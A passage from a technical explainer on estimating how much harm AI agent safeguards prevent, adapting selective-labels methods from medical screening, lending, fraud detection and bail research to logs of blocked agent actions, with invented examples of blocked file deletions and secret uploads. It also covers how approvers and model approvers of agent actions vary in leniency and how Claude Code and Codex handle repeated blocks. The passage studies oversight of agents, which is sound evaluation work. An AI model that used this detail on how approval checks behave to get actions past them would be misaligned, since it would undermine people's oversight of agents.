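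The researchers also simulated 400 rounds of lending with a fixed approval threshold. Reusing data from earlier rounds made almost no difference. A doubly robust method, which combines inverse-probability weighting with a prediction model, became very inaccurate, possibly because a fixed threshold violates positivity. The method that worked best assumed the worst outcome for refused applicants, within limits set by a smoothness assumption like the one Khan and colleagues use.

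The smoothness constant came from that simulation. A lender with a fixed threshold cannot learn it from approved applicants alone, but in another experiment Valdrighi and colleagues estimated it from a small number of applicants accepted at random. A company could likewise let a few randomly chosen blocked actions run and observe their outcomes, but it could hardly justify doing this with uploads of secrets.

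## Filling in missing outcomes from executed actions

When comparable actions ran, an analyst can use their outcomes to estimate the missing outcomes of blocked actions, a method statisticians call imputation. Medical researchers, lenders and fraud teams each developed versions of it. In a few cases, they later learned the true outcomes and could check how accurate their estimates were.

### Applying rates within groups

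Begg and Greenes published the basic correction in 1983, in *Assessment of diagnostic tests when disease verification is subject to selection bias*. Their problem was measuring how many sick patients a screening test detects when doctors order the definitive test mostly for patients who screen positive. The correction has three steps:

1. Group the patients by screening result and by any other recorded factor that influenced who got the definitive test.
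2. In each group, calculate the share of definitively tested patients who have the disease.
3. Apply that share to everyone in the group, then recalculate the screening test's accuracy from the completed totals.

In an invented example, 200 patients screen positive and 800 screen negative. Doctors give the definitive test to 160 of the positives, of whom 80 are sick, and to 80 of the negatives, of whom 4 are sick. Among the 240 patients who got the definitive test, the screening test detected 80 of 84 cases, or 95%. Applying the two rates of sickness (50% and 5%) to all 1,000 patients gives 100 cases among the positives and 40 among the negatives, so the screening test detects 100 of 140 cases, or 71%.

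The correction assumes that outcomes are missing at random within each group, and it needs some definitively tested patients in every group.

The same steps work on the invented example log. Suppose an analyst has no replay results and sorts the actions into two kinds:

| Kind of action | Executed | Harms among executed | Harm rate | Blocked | Estimated harmful if run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File deletions | 500 | 50 | 10% | 400 | 40 |
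| Everything else | 98,500 | 148 | 0.15% | 600 | 0.9 |
| All | 99,000 | 198 | 0.2% | 1,000 | 40.9 |

Group rates give an estimate of about 41 prevented harms, compared with 2 from the crude rate of 0.2%. File deletions make up 40% of the blocked actions but only 0.5% of the executed ones, so they carry little weight in the crude rate. Both estimates assume that no harm follows a block. If 44 harms did follow, as supposed earlier, net prevented harm would be 41 − 44 = −3.

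The total also depends on how the actions are grouped. The "everything else" group includes the emails, scripts, uploads and payments from the positivity check. Giving each of these its own rate raises the total from 41 to about 55, which still excludes the 80 uploads of secrets.

### One fact missing from the log

Suppose a deletion does harm only if the folder had no backup, and then only half the time, because many folders contain nothing that anyone needs. Of the 500 executed deletions, 100 had no backup, which accounts for the 50 harms. The log doesn't record backups, so the analyst applies the 10% rate to all 400 blocked deletions:

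| Blocked deletions without a backup (supposed) | Harmful if run | Estimate from the group rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (5%) | 10 | 40 |
| 80 (20%) | 40 | 40 |
| 320 (80%) | 160 | 40 |

The estimate is right only if backups are equally common among blocked and executed deletions. If approvers check for a backup before allowing a deletion, the true number is higher than 40. The number could also be lower, for example if the safeguard blocks sweeping commands and the teams that issue them keep good backups.

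Replaying a random sample of the blocked deletions would test the estimate. If the harm rate is 10%, about 5 of 50 replayed deletions should be harmful, and finding 20 would show that the blocked deletions were much riskier than the executed ones. In the hypothetical replay results given earlier for the example log, 240 of the 600 blocked actions (the 400 deletions and 200 others) were harmful. The group rates predict about 40, so the estimate fails this test.

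### Reject inference in lending

Lenders use reject inference to fill in the missing repayment outcomes of rejected applicants, usually so that they can build a scoring model that works for everyone who applies. Crook and Banasik (2002), in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, describe reweighting as perhaps the most common of these methods. It applies inverse-probability weighting in four steps:

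1. Fit a model that predicts whether the lender accepted each applicant.
2. Sort all applicants into bands by their predicted chance of acceptance.
3. In a band with A accepted and R rejected applicants, give each accepted applicant a weight of (A + R) / A.
4. Fit the new repayment model to the weighted accepted applicants.

In the example log, each executed file deletion gets a weight of 900 / 500 = 1.8. The 50 harms from executed deletions then count as 90, which gives an estimate of 40 for the blocked deletions. This matches the group-rate estimate because both methods make the same assumption. For lenders, the assumption fails if the old decisions used information that affects repayment but is missing from the new model.

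Extrapolation is simpler. The lender fits a repayment model to accepted applicants, uses it to label each rejected applicant as good or bad, and fits a new model to all applicants.

Another method, parceling, lets the lender assume that rejected applicants are riskier than accepted applicants with similar scores. As Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, the lender sorts rejected applicants into bands by predicted risk, chooses a default rate for each band, and labels that share of the band as defaults. Parceling can work even when outcomes are not missing at random, but only if the lender chooses the right rates, which its own records don't contain. In the example log, assuming that blocked actions are twice as risky as executed ones of the same kind gives 82 prevented harms, and assuming they are four times as risky gives 164.

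### Doubly robust estimation

The estimates so far use either a model of outcomes or a model of selection. A doubly robust estimate combines the two and is right if either model is right, as long as outcomes are missing at random and every kind of action sometimes runs. Let m be the predicted harm rate for an action and e its estimated chance of execution. Then:

harmful blocked actions = sum of m over blocked actions + sum of (1 − e)/e × (Y(run) − m) over executed actions

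The first sum is the outcome model's prediction. The second corrects that prediction using the model's errors on executed actions, giving more weight to errors on the kinds of action that the safeguard often blocks.

Suppose the outcome model ignores the kind of action and predicts 0.2% for everything, while the selection model is correct:

- The predictions for the 1,000 blocked actions add up to 2.
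- The model predicts 1 harm among the 500 executed deletions, but there were 50. The weight is 400/500 = 0.8, so the correction is 0.8 × 49 = 39.2.
- The model predicts 197 harms among the other 98,500 executed actions, but there were 148. The weight is 600/98,500, so the correction is −0.3.

The total is 2 + 39.2 − 0.3 = 40.9, the same as the group-rate estimate. The total is also 40.9 if the outcome model is correct and the selection model gives every action a 99% chance of execution. If both models ignore the kind of action, the estimate falls to 2. If neither includes backups, the estimate is still about 41, no matter how many harmful deletions the safeguard blocked.

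### Tests on loans with known outcomes

In 1997 a British credit provider accepted almost everyone who applied for one of its products during a fixed period, and recorded whom it would normally have rejected. Crook and Banasik counted an account as bad if it went to debt recovery within 12 months. They scored 9,668 applicants from England and Wales with a model fitted to Scottish applicants, then split them into five bands. In the safest band, 10.8% of accounts went bad, compared with 55.1% in the riskiest. They could then treat only the safest band as accepted, estimate the outcomes for everyone else, and compare those estimates with the actual outcomes.

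Counts in Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, make it possible to test group rates directly. Of 6,446 applicants, 1,289 were in the safest band and counted as accepted, and the other 5,157 counted as rejected. The researchers sorted everyone into 15 groups by estimated chance of acceptance. Applying the rate of bad accounts in each group to its rejected applicants gives this comparison:

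| Method | Bad accounts among the 5,157 rejected applicants |
|---|---|
| Crude rate among accepted applicants | 556 |
| Rates within 15 groups | 804 |
| Actual number | 2,014 |

Using group rates closed only 17% of the crude estimate's shortfall. Almost all of the estimated 804 bad accounts come from the group with the lowest chance of acceptance, where the outcomes of 37 accepted applicants are used to estimate those of 4,604 rejected ones. Six of the 37 accounts went bad, and a seventh would have raised the estimate by 124.

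These stand-ins were also unusually good risks. The acceptance model predicted that 167 of the accepted applicants would be rejected, but only 10% of their accounts went bad, compared with 39% for applicants who counted as rejected. The original score probably reflected information about them that the acceptance model lacked. Similarly, a dangerous-looking command that a safeguard allowed may have been safer than its logged features suggest.

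Reweighting also made the lender's predictions worse. When the lender accepted only the safest band, an ordinary repayment model had a ranking accuracy of 0.782 on all applicants. Reweighting lowered this to 0.737, while a model fitted to everyone's outcomes reached 0.805. Crook and Banasik called extrapolation "both useless and harmless".

Knowing the overall share of bad accounts was more useful. The ordinary model classified 70.2% of applicants correctly. Setting its cutoff to match the true share raised this to 72.6%, close to the 73.7% for a model that had every applicant's outcome. For a safeguard, replaying a small random sample of blocked actions to estimate their harm rate may therefore help more than reweighting executed actions in elaborate ways.

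Kozodoi and colleagues used a different kind of check, a sample of 1,967 loans that the microlender Monedo had approved at random in Spain. A loan counted as bad if payments were late for at least three months in a row. Of the randomly approved loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo had accepted in the usual way. Monedo had historically accepted 20–40% of applicants, so these figures imply that roughly 73–84% of loans to rejected applicants would have gone bad, about twice the rate for accepted applicants.

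The researchers used the random sample to test several ways of estimating how many loans would go bad if a new scoring model chose which applications to approve:

| Method | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | 3.6 |
| Reweighting | 3.2 |
| Doubly robust | 11.7 |
| Random outcomes based on earlier risk scores | 1.3 |

Doubly robust estimation did much worse than ignoring rejected applicants. The researchers attribute this partly to the difficulty of predicting with 2,409 features, and partly to changes they had to make to apply the method to lending. The result shows that the method's theoretical guarantee can be of little use when both models are poor, though it doesn't rule out using the method on a simpler log.

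The most accurate method, which the researchers developed, gives each rejected applicant a random outcome, using the default probability from an earlier scoring model, and then calculates the measure of interest. It repeats both steps many times and averages the results. An analyst could do the same for blocked actions using a safeguard's risk scores, but only if those scores are reasonable estimates of the probability of harm, and many safeguards give a verdict without a score.

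Kozodoi and colleagues also compared ten ways of training the scoring model. Labeling every rejected applicant as bad, the lending equivalent of the block count, gave the lowest ranking accuracy (0.668, compared with 0.798 for ignoring rejected applicants). The best method reached 0.817. It excluded the rejected applicants who were least and most like the accepted ones and, of the rest, labeled only those with a confident prediction. The researchers still describe the potential of reject inference as modest.

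### Evidence from payment fraud

Fraud teams face almost the same question as an analyst with a log of blocked actions, because they want to know what share of blocked payments was fraudulent. Tocker (2022), in *Virtual Control Group*, tested several estimates on a public set of 284,807 card payments, 492 of them fraudulent. In each of 1,000 trials, a mock fraud policy picked 100 payments to block. Tocker hid their outcomes, estimated the share that was fraudulent, and compared it with the truth:

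| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Match each blocked payment to ten allowed ones with similar predicted risk | 3.3 |
| Outcome model alone | 5.1 |
| Outcome model fitted with selection weights | 7.6 |
| Selection weights alone | 8.8 |

This evidence is weaker than the lending results. The mock policy used only features in the dataset, so no hidden factor affected which payments it blocked. Also, in Tocker's results, the root-mean-square error is smaller than the average absolute error for four of the six methods tested, which is mathematically impossible. The ranking of the methods is therefore tentative.

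Tocker's simulations also show that confidence intervals can be too narrow. When the outcome model had the wrong mathematical form, 95% intervals from the methods that used it contained the true value in only 72–76% of trials. A narrow interval around the estimate of 41 prevented harms in the example log could be just as misleading.

Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *SR-Fraud*, borrowed outcomes only from the most similar cases. In their system for the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, a language model rates each payment's risk from 1 to 5 and blocks those rated 4 or 5. The system uses fraud rates among level-3 payments that went through to decide which level-4 payments to release. They tested this on past payments with known outcomes, including ones the model would have blocked. When the system used the true outcomes instead of level-3 fraud rates, it released a slightly narrower range of the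 same general type of payment and caught 2.7 percentage points more of the fraud. Tan and colleagues consider level-3 payments a practical substitute but caution that they don't reveal the outcomes of individual blocked payments. The test provides no evidence about level 5, where the most dangerous payments should be.

Fraud teams can also observe some outcomes directly by releasing a few payments they would normally block. Manapat, in *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, explains how the payments company Stripe can evaluate a model correctly by adding randomness to live decisions. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) suggests favoring the release of payments with a lower expected cost or a more uncertain prediction. An analyst who knows each payment's chance of release can correct for this preference. But Tocker points out that such control groups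 let fraud through, and that regulations or the design of a product often rule them out.

### When good results on known cases mislead

Two medical studies from 2026 show that an outcome model can do well on observed cases and badly on the rest. Schubert and colleagues trained three models on heart recordings from patients who had undergone cardiac catheterization, an invasive examination. Among those patients, the models predicted who would need a procedure to restore blood flow with a ranking accuracy of 0.74 to 0.77. Among patients who had neither catheterization nor a stress test, the models' ranking accuracy for major cardiac events within 30 days was 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing. Part of the drop may be due to the difference in outcomes.

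In a simulation of the same problem, reweighting kept the ranking from reversing when it included the information behind the doctors' choices, but not when it was based only on the models' own input.

A model trained on executed actions could fail in the same way. If approvers let an agent delete a production database only after someone confirms a fresh backup, the model would learn that such deletions are safe.

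*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* examines 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered, usually because doctors had withdrawn life support or another condition had intervened. Three to five experts estimated each of these patients' chances. Two models ranked the patients with known outcomes almost equally well (0.882 and 0.884). But for the patients with unknown outcomes, one model's estimates differed from the experts' by an average of 41 percentage points, and the other's by 5.

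The comparison shows that two models can rank executed actions equally well but give very different estimates of prevented harm. It doesn't show which model was right about those patients, because the experts' estimates could be wrong too. The model closer to the experts also gave much less accurate probabilities for patients with known outcomes.

### Treating expert agreement as an outcome

In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova fill in outcomes only where human experts consistently make the same decision. In their test on the child-abuse hotline, they labeled a report harmless if it was of a kind that workers almost never investigate. They then trained the outcome model on these reports and the investigated ones, and in one version added weights to correct for the remaining selection bias.

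The data covered 83,311 reports about 47,305 children. For investigated reports, the outcome was whether the child was placed outside the home within two years. Adding the inferred labels barely changed overall accuracy, probably because workers were rarely that consistent in dismissing reports. The method did much better on a partly artificial version of the data, in which the researchers had made the consistent decisions correct by design. That test shows how much the method gains when the experts are right, but it doesn't measure how often the experts are right.

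The assumption is harder to defend for blocked actions. Hotline workers may investigate on a slight suspicion, so a report they consistently dismiss is probably harmless. A careful approver also needs only a slight suspicion to block an action. If every approver blocks any action with at least a 10% chance of harm, a unanimous block may mean only a 10% risk. Labeling 80 such actions as harmful would then count 80 prevented harms when the expected number was 8.

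Experts can also share a mistake. The researchers acknowledge that consistency may come from common misconceptions or biases, and leave that problem to future work. Suppose the approvers in the example log blocked all 80 uploads of secrets because they all assumed that a file named "credentials" contains working passwords. If 50 of the files contain only expired test passwords, at most 30 of the uploads would have done harm. Checking whether the passwords still work would reveal the mistake, but asking more approvers who share the assumption wouldn't.

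## How bail research used differences between judges

Estimates based on executed actions fail when approvers act on facts missing from the log. Bail researchers have the same problem with judges, and they partly solve it by comparing judges with each other.

After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides at a short hearing whether to release the defendant until trial. A released defendant may miss a court date or be arrested again, which researchers call pretrial misconduct. A detained defendant can do neither, so that outcome is missing. Judges also notice things the records omit, such as how a defendant behaves or whether relatives came to the hearing. If they use this information well, the outcomes are not missing at random.

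However, which judge hears a case depends mostly on the schedule. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) treats New York's assignment of cases to judges as close to random among cases heard in the same court at the same time. If so, each judge gets a similar mix of defendants, even in characteristics that nobody recorded. Because some judges release many more people than others, the schedule works like an experiment. Lenient judges release some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, and those defendants' outcomes enter the records.

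In an invented example, three judges each hear 1,000 randomly assigned cases:

| Judge | Released | Released defendants with misconduct | Misconduct rate among the released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 900 | 135 | 15.0% |
| Middle | 700 | 75 | 10.7% |
| Strict | 500 | 35 | 7.0% |

### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method called contraction. It tests whether a prediction model would choose whom to detain better than a judge does, and it works as follows:

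1. Find the judge with the highest release rate among those with enough cases.
2. Use the model to rank the defendants whom this judge released, from riskiest to safest.
3. Move the riskiest of them to the detained group, on paper, until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge.
4. Count the misconduct among the defendants who are still released and divide it by the lenient judge's whole caseload.
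5. Compare the result with the stricter judge's misconduct, divided by that judge's whole caseload.

To match the middle judge in the example, the model has to detain 200 of the lenient judge's 900 released defendants. Suppose 80 of those 200 had committed misconduct. That leaves 55 cases of misconduct among 700 released defendants, or 5.5% of the caseload. The middle judge also released 700 people, but with 75 cases of misconduct, or 7.5%. The model did better at the same release rate, and the comparison used only observed outcomes.

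Contraction can evaluate only policies that are stricter than the lenient judge. It can remove people from the released group but can't add any, because no one observed what the 100 defendants detained by the lenient judge would have done if released. It therefore can't evaluate a model that would release 95% of defendants. It also can't fully evaluate a model that would release 70%, if that 70% includes some of those 100 people. Contraction evaluates a combination in which the lenient judge detains 100 people and the model then detains 200 more. This makes little difference if the model would also have detained nearly all of the 100. If the model would have released many of them, it could do better or worse on its own than the combination does.

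Contraction can only evaluate policies with release rates up to that of the court's most lenient judge. If that judge releases half of all defendants, contraction can't evaluate a policy that releases more than half.

The precision of the estimate depends on how many cases that judge handled. The 95% confidence interval for the model's 5.5% is about 4% to 7% with 1,000 cases and roughly 1% to 10% with 100. Even with 1,000 cases per judge, the model's advantage of two percentage points over the middle judge could be due to chance. Judges with few cases can also appear lenient by chance, so picking the judge with the highest release rate is risky. Researchers can reduce both problems by pooling judges with similar release rates.

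*The Selective Labels Problem* reports tests of contraction on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. The main advantage of contraction is that it works even when human decision-makers use information the model lacks, as long as the decision-makers receive comparable cases.

### The New York study

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied this approach to about 758,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. They trained a model on released defendants to predict risk from a defendant's current charge, criminal record and age. Their main outcome was whether the defendant failed to appear in court, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk. The study uses "crime" as shorthand for this outcome, which is easy to miss in its headline figures.

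As with refused loans, outcomes are missing only where the model would release someone whom the judge detained. The researchers therefore grouped judges into fifths by leniency, comparing judges who worked in the same place and period. They started with the defendants released by the most lenient fifth and used the model to choose more of them to detain until the release rate matched that of each stricter group. The stricter judges had not picked the riskiest people for their additional detentions. By following the model, they could have achieved the same reduction in missed court dates with about half as many additional detentions, or a reduction about three-quarters larger with the same number.

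The best-known results come from a simulation that redoes the release decision for every defendant, including those whom judges detained. If the model chose whom to release, "crime" would fall by up to 24.7% with no change in the share of defendants in jail, or the share in jail would fall by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. These figures are less secure than the contraction results because they require outcomes for detained defendants, which the researchers estimated from released defendants with similar records. This estimate relies again on the missing-at-random assumption.

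The researchers had assumed that detained defendants were as risky as released ones with the same predicted risk. When they supposed instead that detained defendants were riskier, the gains shrank but did not disappear. They also trained a second model to imitate the judges' usual decisions from the recorded features alone. Following these predicted decisions gave better results than the judges' actual decisions. If the judges had been making good use of what they saw at the hearing, removing that information should have made the decisions worse, so much of it seems to have been noise, at least in this setting.

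Judges may also care about outcomes that the model was not trained on. A model that prevented missed court dates by releasing more violent people would probably not be an improvement. Kleinberg and colleagues found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, and that the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

These results show that judges could detain people more effectively. They don't directly show what share of detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, which is the counterpart of block precision. Researchers can use differences between judges to estimate that share for some of those defendants.

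### The harm rate of marginal cases

The middle judge released 200 fewer people than the lenient judge and had 60 fewer cases of misconduct. If the only difference is that the middle judge detained those 200 people, they account for the 60 cases, and their misconduct rate was 60 / 200 = 30%.

To derive this in general, let L be a judge's leniency, the share of cases that end in release, and let M be that judge's misconduct as a share of all cases. Suppose that a stricter judge detains everyone whom a more lenient judge would detain. Every case then belongs to one of three groups:

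| What the two judges would do | Share of cases | Contribution to the difference in M |
|---|---|---|
| Both release | L(strict) | None, because the same misconduct follows under either judge |
| Only the lenient judge releases | L(lenient) − L(strict) | All of it |
| Both detain | 1 − L(lenient) | None, because no misconduct can follow |

The difference in M therefore equals the share of cases in the middle row times their misconduct rate. Dividing by that share gives:

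misconduct rate of marginal cases = [M(lenient) − M(strict)] ÷ [L(lenient) − L(strict)]

This is (13.5% − 7.5%) ÷ (90% − 70%) = 30% between the lenient and middle judges, and (7.5% − 3.5%) ÷ (70% − 50%) = 20% between the middle and strict judges. The marginal cases become riskier as judges become more lenient, as expected if judges release the safest people first.

M has to be the misconduct rate over all cases. Using the rates among released defendants instead would give (15.0% − 10.7%) ÷ 20% = 21%, which is not the misconduct rate of any group.

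The formula gives a result for 200 of the 300 people the middle judge detained, although that judge never observed any of their outcomes. It doesn't show which people make up the 200, and it gives no information about the other 100, whom the lenient judge would also have detained.

The estimate depends on three conditions:

- Assignment is random. If the lenient judge works in a court that handles more serious arrests, part of the difference in misconduct comes from the court. Researchers can compare the recorded features of each judge's cases, but a good match there doesn't prove that unrecorded features match as well.
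- Judges affect misconduct only through release. Suppose the middle judge also sends reminders to released defendants, and these prevent 10 missed court dates. Without them, that judge would have had 85 cases of misconduct instead of 75, and the true rate for the marginal cases would be 50 / 200 = 25%. The formula would still give 30%.
- A stricter judge detains everyone whom a more lenient one would. Economists call this monotonicity, and judges can break it by weighing the same evidence differently.

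The estimate is also noisy, because it divides one difference by another. With 1,000 cases per judge, the 95% confidence interval for the 30% estimate is roughly 16% to 44%. If the two release rates were only 2 percentage points apart instead of 20, the interval would be about ten times as wide, too wide to be useful. The method therefore needs a large gap in leniency as much as it needs a large number of cases.

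### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

That leaves the people whom even the lenient judge detains. To estimate their risk, Arnold and colleagues start by imagining a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. Because she gets the same mix of cases as the other judges, the misconduct rate among the people she releases is almost equal to the rate if every defendant were released.

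No judge releases every defendant, so the researchers plot each judge's misconduct rate among released defendants against that judge's release rate, fit a line, and extend it to a release rate of 100%. They used 595,186 New York cases, handled by 268 judges between November 2008 and November 2013, and estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would have engaged in misconduct if released. Misconduct includes rearrest as well as failure to appear, so these rates are not comparable with the rates of missed court dates in the study by Kleinberg and colleagues.

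Once the overall rate is known, the rate among the people whom a particular judge detained follows by subtraction. If that judge releases a share L of defendants, and a share r of the released go on to misconduct, then:

misconduct rate of the detained = (overall rate − L × r) ÷ (1 − L)

For the three invented judges, the answer depends on which line the researcher fits:

| Line fitted to the judges' rates | Misconduct if everyone were released | Implied misconduct among the lenient judge's 100 detained defendants |
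|---|---|---|
| Straight line through all three | 16.9% | 34 |
| Straight line through the two most lenient | 17.1% | 36 |
| Curve through all three | 17.4% | 39 |

The overall rates differ by half a percentage point, but the implied rates for the detained differ by five points, because dividing by 1 − L, which is 0.1 here, multiplies any error in the overall rate by ten. For a safeguard that blocks 1% of actions, as in the invented example log, the same calculation would multiply the error by 100.

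All three lines also assume that the pattern among the judges continues beyond the most lenient one. If the last 100 defendants face charges so serious that every judge detains them, they may be very different from the marginal cases on which the line is based. The records don't show how many of them would have committed misconduct if released, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 13.5% (if none would have) to 23.5% (if all would have). The extrapolation is therefore most convincing when some judges already release almost everyone. When fitting their lines, Arnold and colleagues give more weight to judges whose release rates are close to the point being estimated and to judges whose rates are more precise.

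Unlike the formula for marginal cases, this method requires neither monotonicity nor a model of how judges decide, as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) explain in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*. It does require random assignment and enough variation in release rates to make the extrapolation reliable. Economists call the underlying idea "identification at infinity" because it relies on cases where there is almost no selection.

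An average of this kind can also be used to measure discrimination, which is why the researchers developed the method. They trained a model to predict misconduct and had it recommend release for 73% of defendants, the same share that New York's judges released. To compare white and Black defendants who posed the same actual risk, they also had to estimate, by the same extrapolation, how often the model recommended release for people who would commit misconduct if released. The figures imply that the model would release about 65% of the white defendants in this group and 49% of the Black defendants. Averaged over people who would and would not commit misconduct, the gap in release rates was 7.9 percentage points.

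When the researchers calculated the same gap from released defendants alone, it was 1.2 points smaller, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Selective labels therefore biased this measure only slightly. They could still bias other measures more, because a gap between two groups can stay almost the same even when the estimated risk in both groups is too low, as the errors partly cancel.

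Correcting for selection made more difference to predictive accuracy. In the 2024 study, Arnold and colleagues built a model that used extrapolated averages instead of data on released defendants only. The model also removed racial differences in its inputs among people with the same misconduct potential. They estimate that its mean squared error was 12.1% lower than a conventional model's, and they attribute the improvement to the correction for unobserved outcomes.

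### Learning from several decision-makers

Contraction evaluates an existing model. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use differences between decision-makers to train a new one. They describe earlier methods, including contraction, as heuristic, and treat the assignment of a decision-maker as an instrumental variable. An instrumental variable, a standard tool in economics, is something that affects a decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome.

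For cases with the same recorded features, their formula for the misconduct rate is:

misconduct rate = Cov(misconduct recorded, judge) ÷ Cov(release, judge)

Cov is covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. With only two judges, the formula reduces to the difference in recorded misconduct divided by the difference in release rates. This is the same calculation that gave 30% for marginal cases, but here the result is supposed to apply to every defendant with those features, including those both judges would detain.

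The wider claim needs a stronger assumption. Unrecorded facts may affect both a defendant's risk and how much judges differ over that defendant, but the two effects must be uncorrelated. This means that, among defendants with the same record, those whom judges disagree about must be no riskier or safer on average than the rest. Chen and colleagues prove that their formula is correct if and only if this assumption holds.

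The assumption is false in the invented example. Suppose all the defendants have identical records. A misconduct rate of 30% would mean 300 cases among 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge's 900 released defendants account for 135 of them, so the other 165 would have to come from only 100 detained people. The formula should also give the same answer for any pair of judges, but comparing the middle and strict judges gives 20% instead of 30%. These two tests can show that the assumption is wrong in real data, but passing them wouldn't prove it right.

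Judges usually detain people because they consider them risky, so risk and disagreement are probably correlated. Chen and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many applications. When it fails, they calculate bounds instead of a single rate.

Once they have estimated misconduct rates, the researchers train a classifier that gives more weight to mistakes on clear cases. With two possible outcomes, the weight is the distance between the estimated misconduct rate and 50%. If the rate for a type of case is 52%, predicting "no misconduct" is wrong only slightly more often than predicting "misconduct", so the mistake has a weight of 0.02. At 95%, the weight is 0.45. This lets the researchers train on estimated rates without assigning an outcome to any individual detained defendant.

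The framework treats a defendant's outcome after release as the same whichever judge makes the decision, which guarantees the condition that judges affect outcomes only through release. In practice, that condition can fail, for example if one judge's reminders make defendants more likely to return to court.

### Modeling what the judge saw

A detention is itself evidence about a defendant, and the evidence is stronger when it comes from a lenient judge. In an invented group of people with identical records, 20% have a hidden problem that gives them a 50% chance of misconduct. The rest have a 5% chance. A lenient judge detains 40% of those with the problem and 2% of the others, while a strict judge detains 90% and 40%:

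| Judge | Detained defendants with the hidden problem | Average risk of the detained |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 83% | 42.5% |
| Strict | 36% | 21% |

Among the people the lenient judge released, the misconduct rate is 11%. Applying that rate to detained people with the same records would greatly underestimate their risk.

Laine, Hyttinen and Mathioudakis (2020), in *Evaluating Decision Makers over Selectively Labelled Data*, turned this reasoning into an alternative to contraction. They combine all unrecorded information into one hidden number u for each defendant, and write x for the recorded features. Two equations describe the judge's decision and the defendant's behavior:

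chance of release = logistic(judge's leniency + g₁x + g₂u)

chance of no misconduct if released = logistic(b₀ + b₁x + b₂u)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The coefficients g and b determine how strongly x and u influence the decision and the outcome. Each judge has a separate leniency term. The method then proceeds in three steps:

1. Fit both equations to all the cases together, which gives a range of plausible values for the coefficients and for each judge's leniency.
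2. For each detained defendant, use the recorded features, the judge's leniency and the fact of detention to work out which values of u are likely.
3. Average the chance of misconduct over those values, and repeat for many plausible sets of coefficients.

The method gives each detained defendant an estimated probability of misconduct if released, instead of a yes-or-no outcome. To evaluate a new policy, the analyst counts zero misconduct for anyone the policy would detain. For anyone it would release, the analyst uses the recorded outcome if the judge also released them and the estimated probability if the judge detained them. Unlike contraction, the method uses every judge's cases and can evaluate policies more lenient than any judge in the data. Laine and colleagues found it more accurate and robust than earlier methods on real and synthetic data.

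The method's wider reach depends on assuming that the hidden number, u, follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that every judge has the same coefficients. Judges can therefore differ in how much risk they accept, but not in what they regard as risky. If one judge gives great weight to family support and another ignores it, the method may treat that as a difference in leniency and lead to wrong conclusions about the people each judge detained.

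If every judge would detain a defendant, there is no observed outcome that could correct such a mistake. These defendants' estimated risk depends on the bell curve and the logistic equations, just as Arnold and colleagues' estimate depends on the line they extend to 100%. A good fit to released defendants can't confirm either choice.

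## Using differences between approvers of agent actions

Like bail judges, approvers of agent actions differ in how strict they are. If actions are assigned to approvers at random, the calculation that bail researchers use for marginal defendants also works for marginal actions, which a stricter approver would block and a more lenient one would allow. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used differences in leniency between approvers of agent actions this way.

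### Where leniency varies

| Source of variation | Do actions reach approvers by chance? |
|---|---|
| Reviewers on a shared queue | Nearly, if each action goes to the next free reviewer, but not if reviewers pick cases or pass on the hard ones |
| Two versions of a model approver | Yes, if the company splits traffic at random, but not if customers choose the version |
| Repeated samples from one model approver | Yes, for actions on which its verdict varies |
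| A policy change on a known date | No, but actions shortly before and after may be similar |
| Users who approve their own agents' actions | No |

Users who approve their own agents' actions also set the tasks, so lenient and strict approvers may be reviewing different kinds of actions. An engineer who approves everything may work only on disposable test machines, while a colleague who maintains a payment system reads every command. The lenient engineer's agent could then cause less harm than the strict colleague's for reasons unrelated to approval. Comparing early and late decisions in a session has a similar problem. Approval fatigue makes people more lenient late in a session, but late actions also differ from early ones.

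Repeated sampling works because a language model's output is partly random, so a model approver may allow an action on one run and block it on the next. An analyst who saved the approver's input can run the approver on it another 20 times. If 15 of the 20 verdicts are "allow", the action had roughly a 75% chance of running. Among actions with that chance, which ones ran was random, so the harm rate of those that ran also applies to those that were blocked. This method can't estimate the harm from actions that the approver blocks every time.

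A company can also build a strict and a lenient approver from the same model by sampling five verdicts per action. The strict rule blocks the action if any verdict is "block", and the lenient rule blocks it only if at least three are. The company then picks a rule at random for each session. Given the same five verdicts, the strict rule blocks every action the lenient rule blocks, so monotonicity holds by design.

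Policy changes are harder to use. Auto mode became Claude Code's default on several plans in August 2026, but a before-and-after comparison would also reflect new models, or the longer tasks that people assign when they don't have to watch the agent. Anthropic initially left Enterprise customers to opt in, so subtracting the change among them would remove some of these effects if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The analyst should compare everyone on each plan, whatever mode they used, because people who had already chosen a default could keep it.

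Random assignment can also fail during a session. Claude Code falls back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and Codex stops the run after repeated denials. Actions that follow many blocks therefore reach a different approver or never happen. To avoid this, a company can randomly assign whole sessions to approvers and count all later harm under the original approver.

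### What the example log shows

Suppose that, in the invented example log, a random half of the actions went to strict approvers and the other half to lenient ones:

| Approvers | Reviewed | Executed | Blocked | Harms from executed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50,000 | 49,300 | 700 | 39 |
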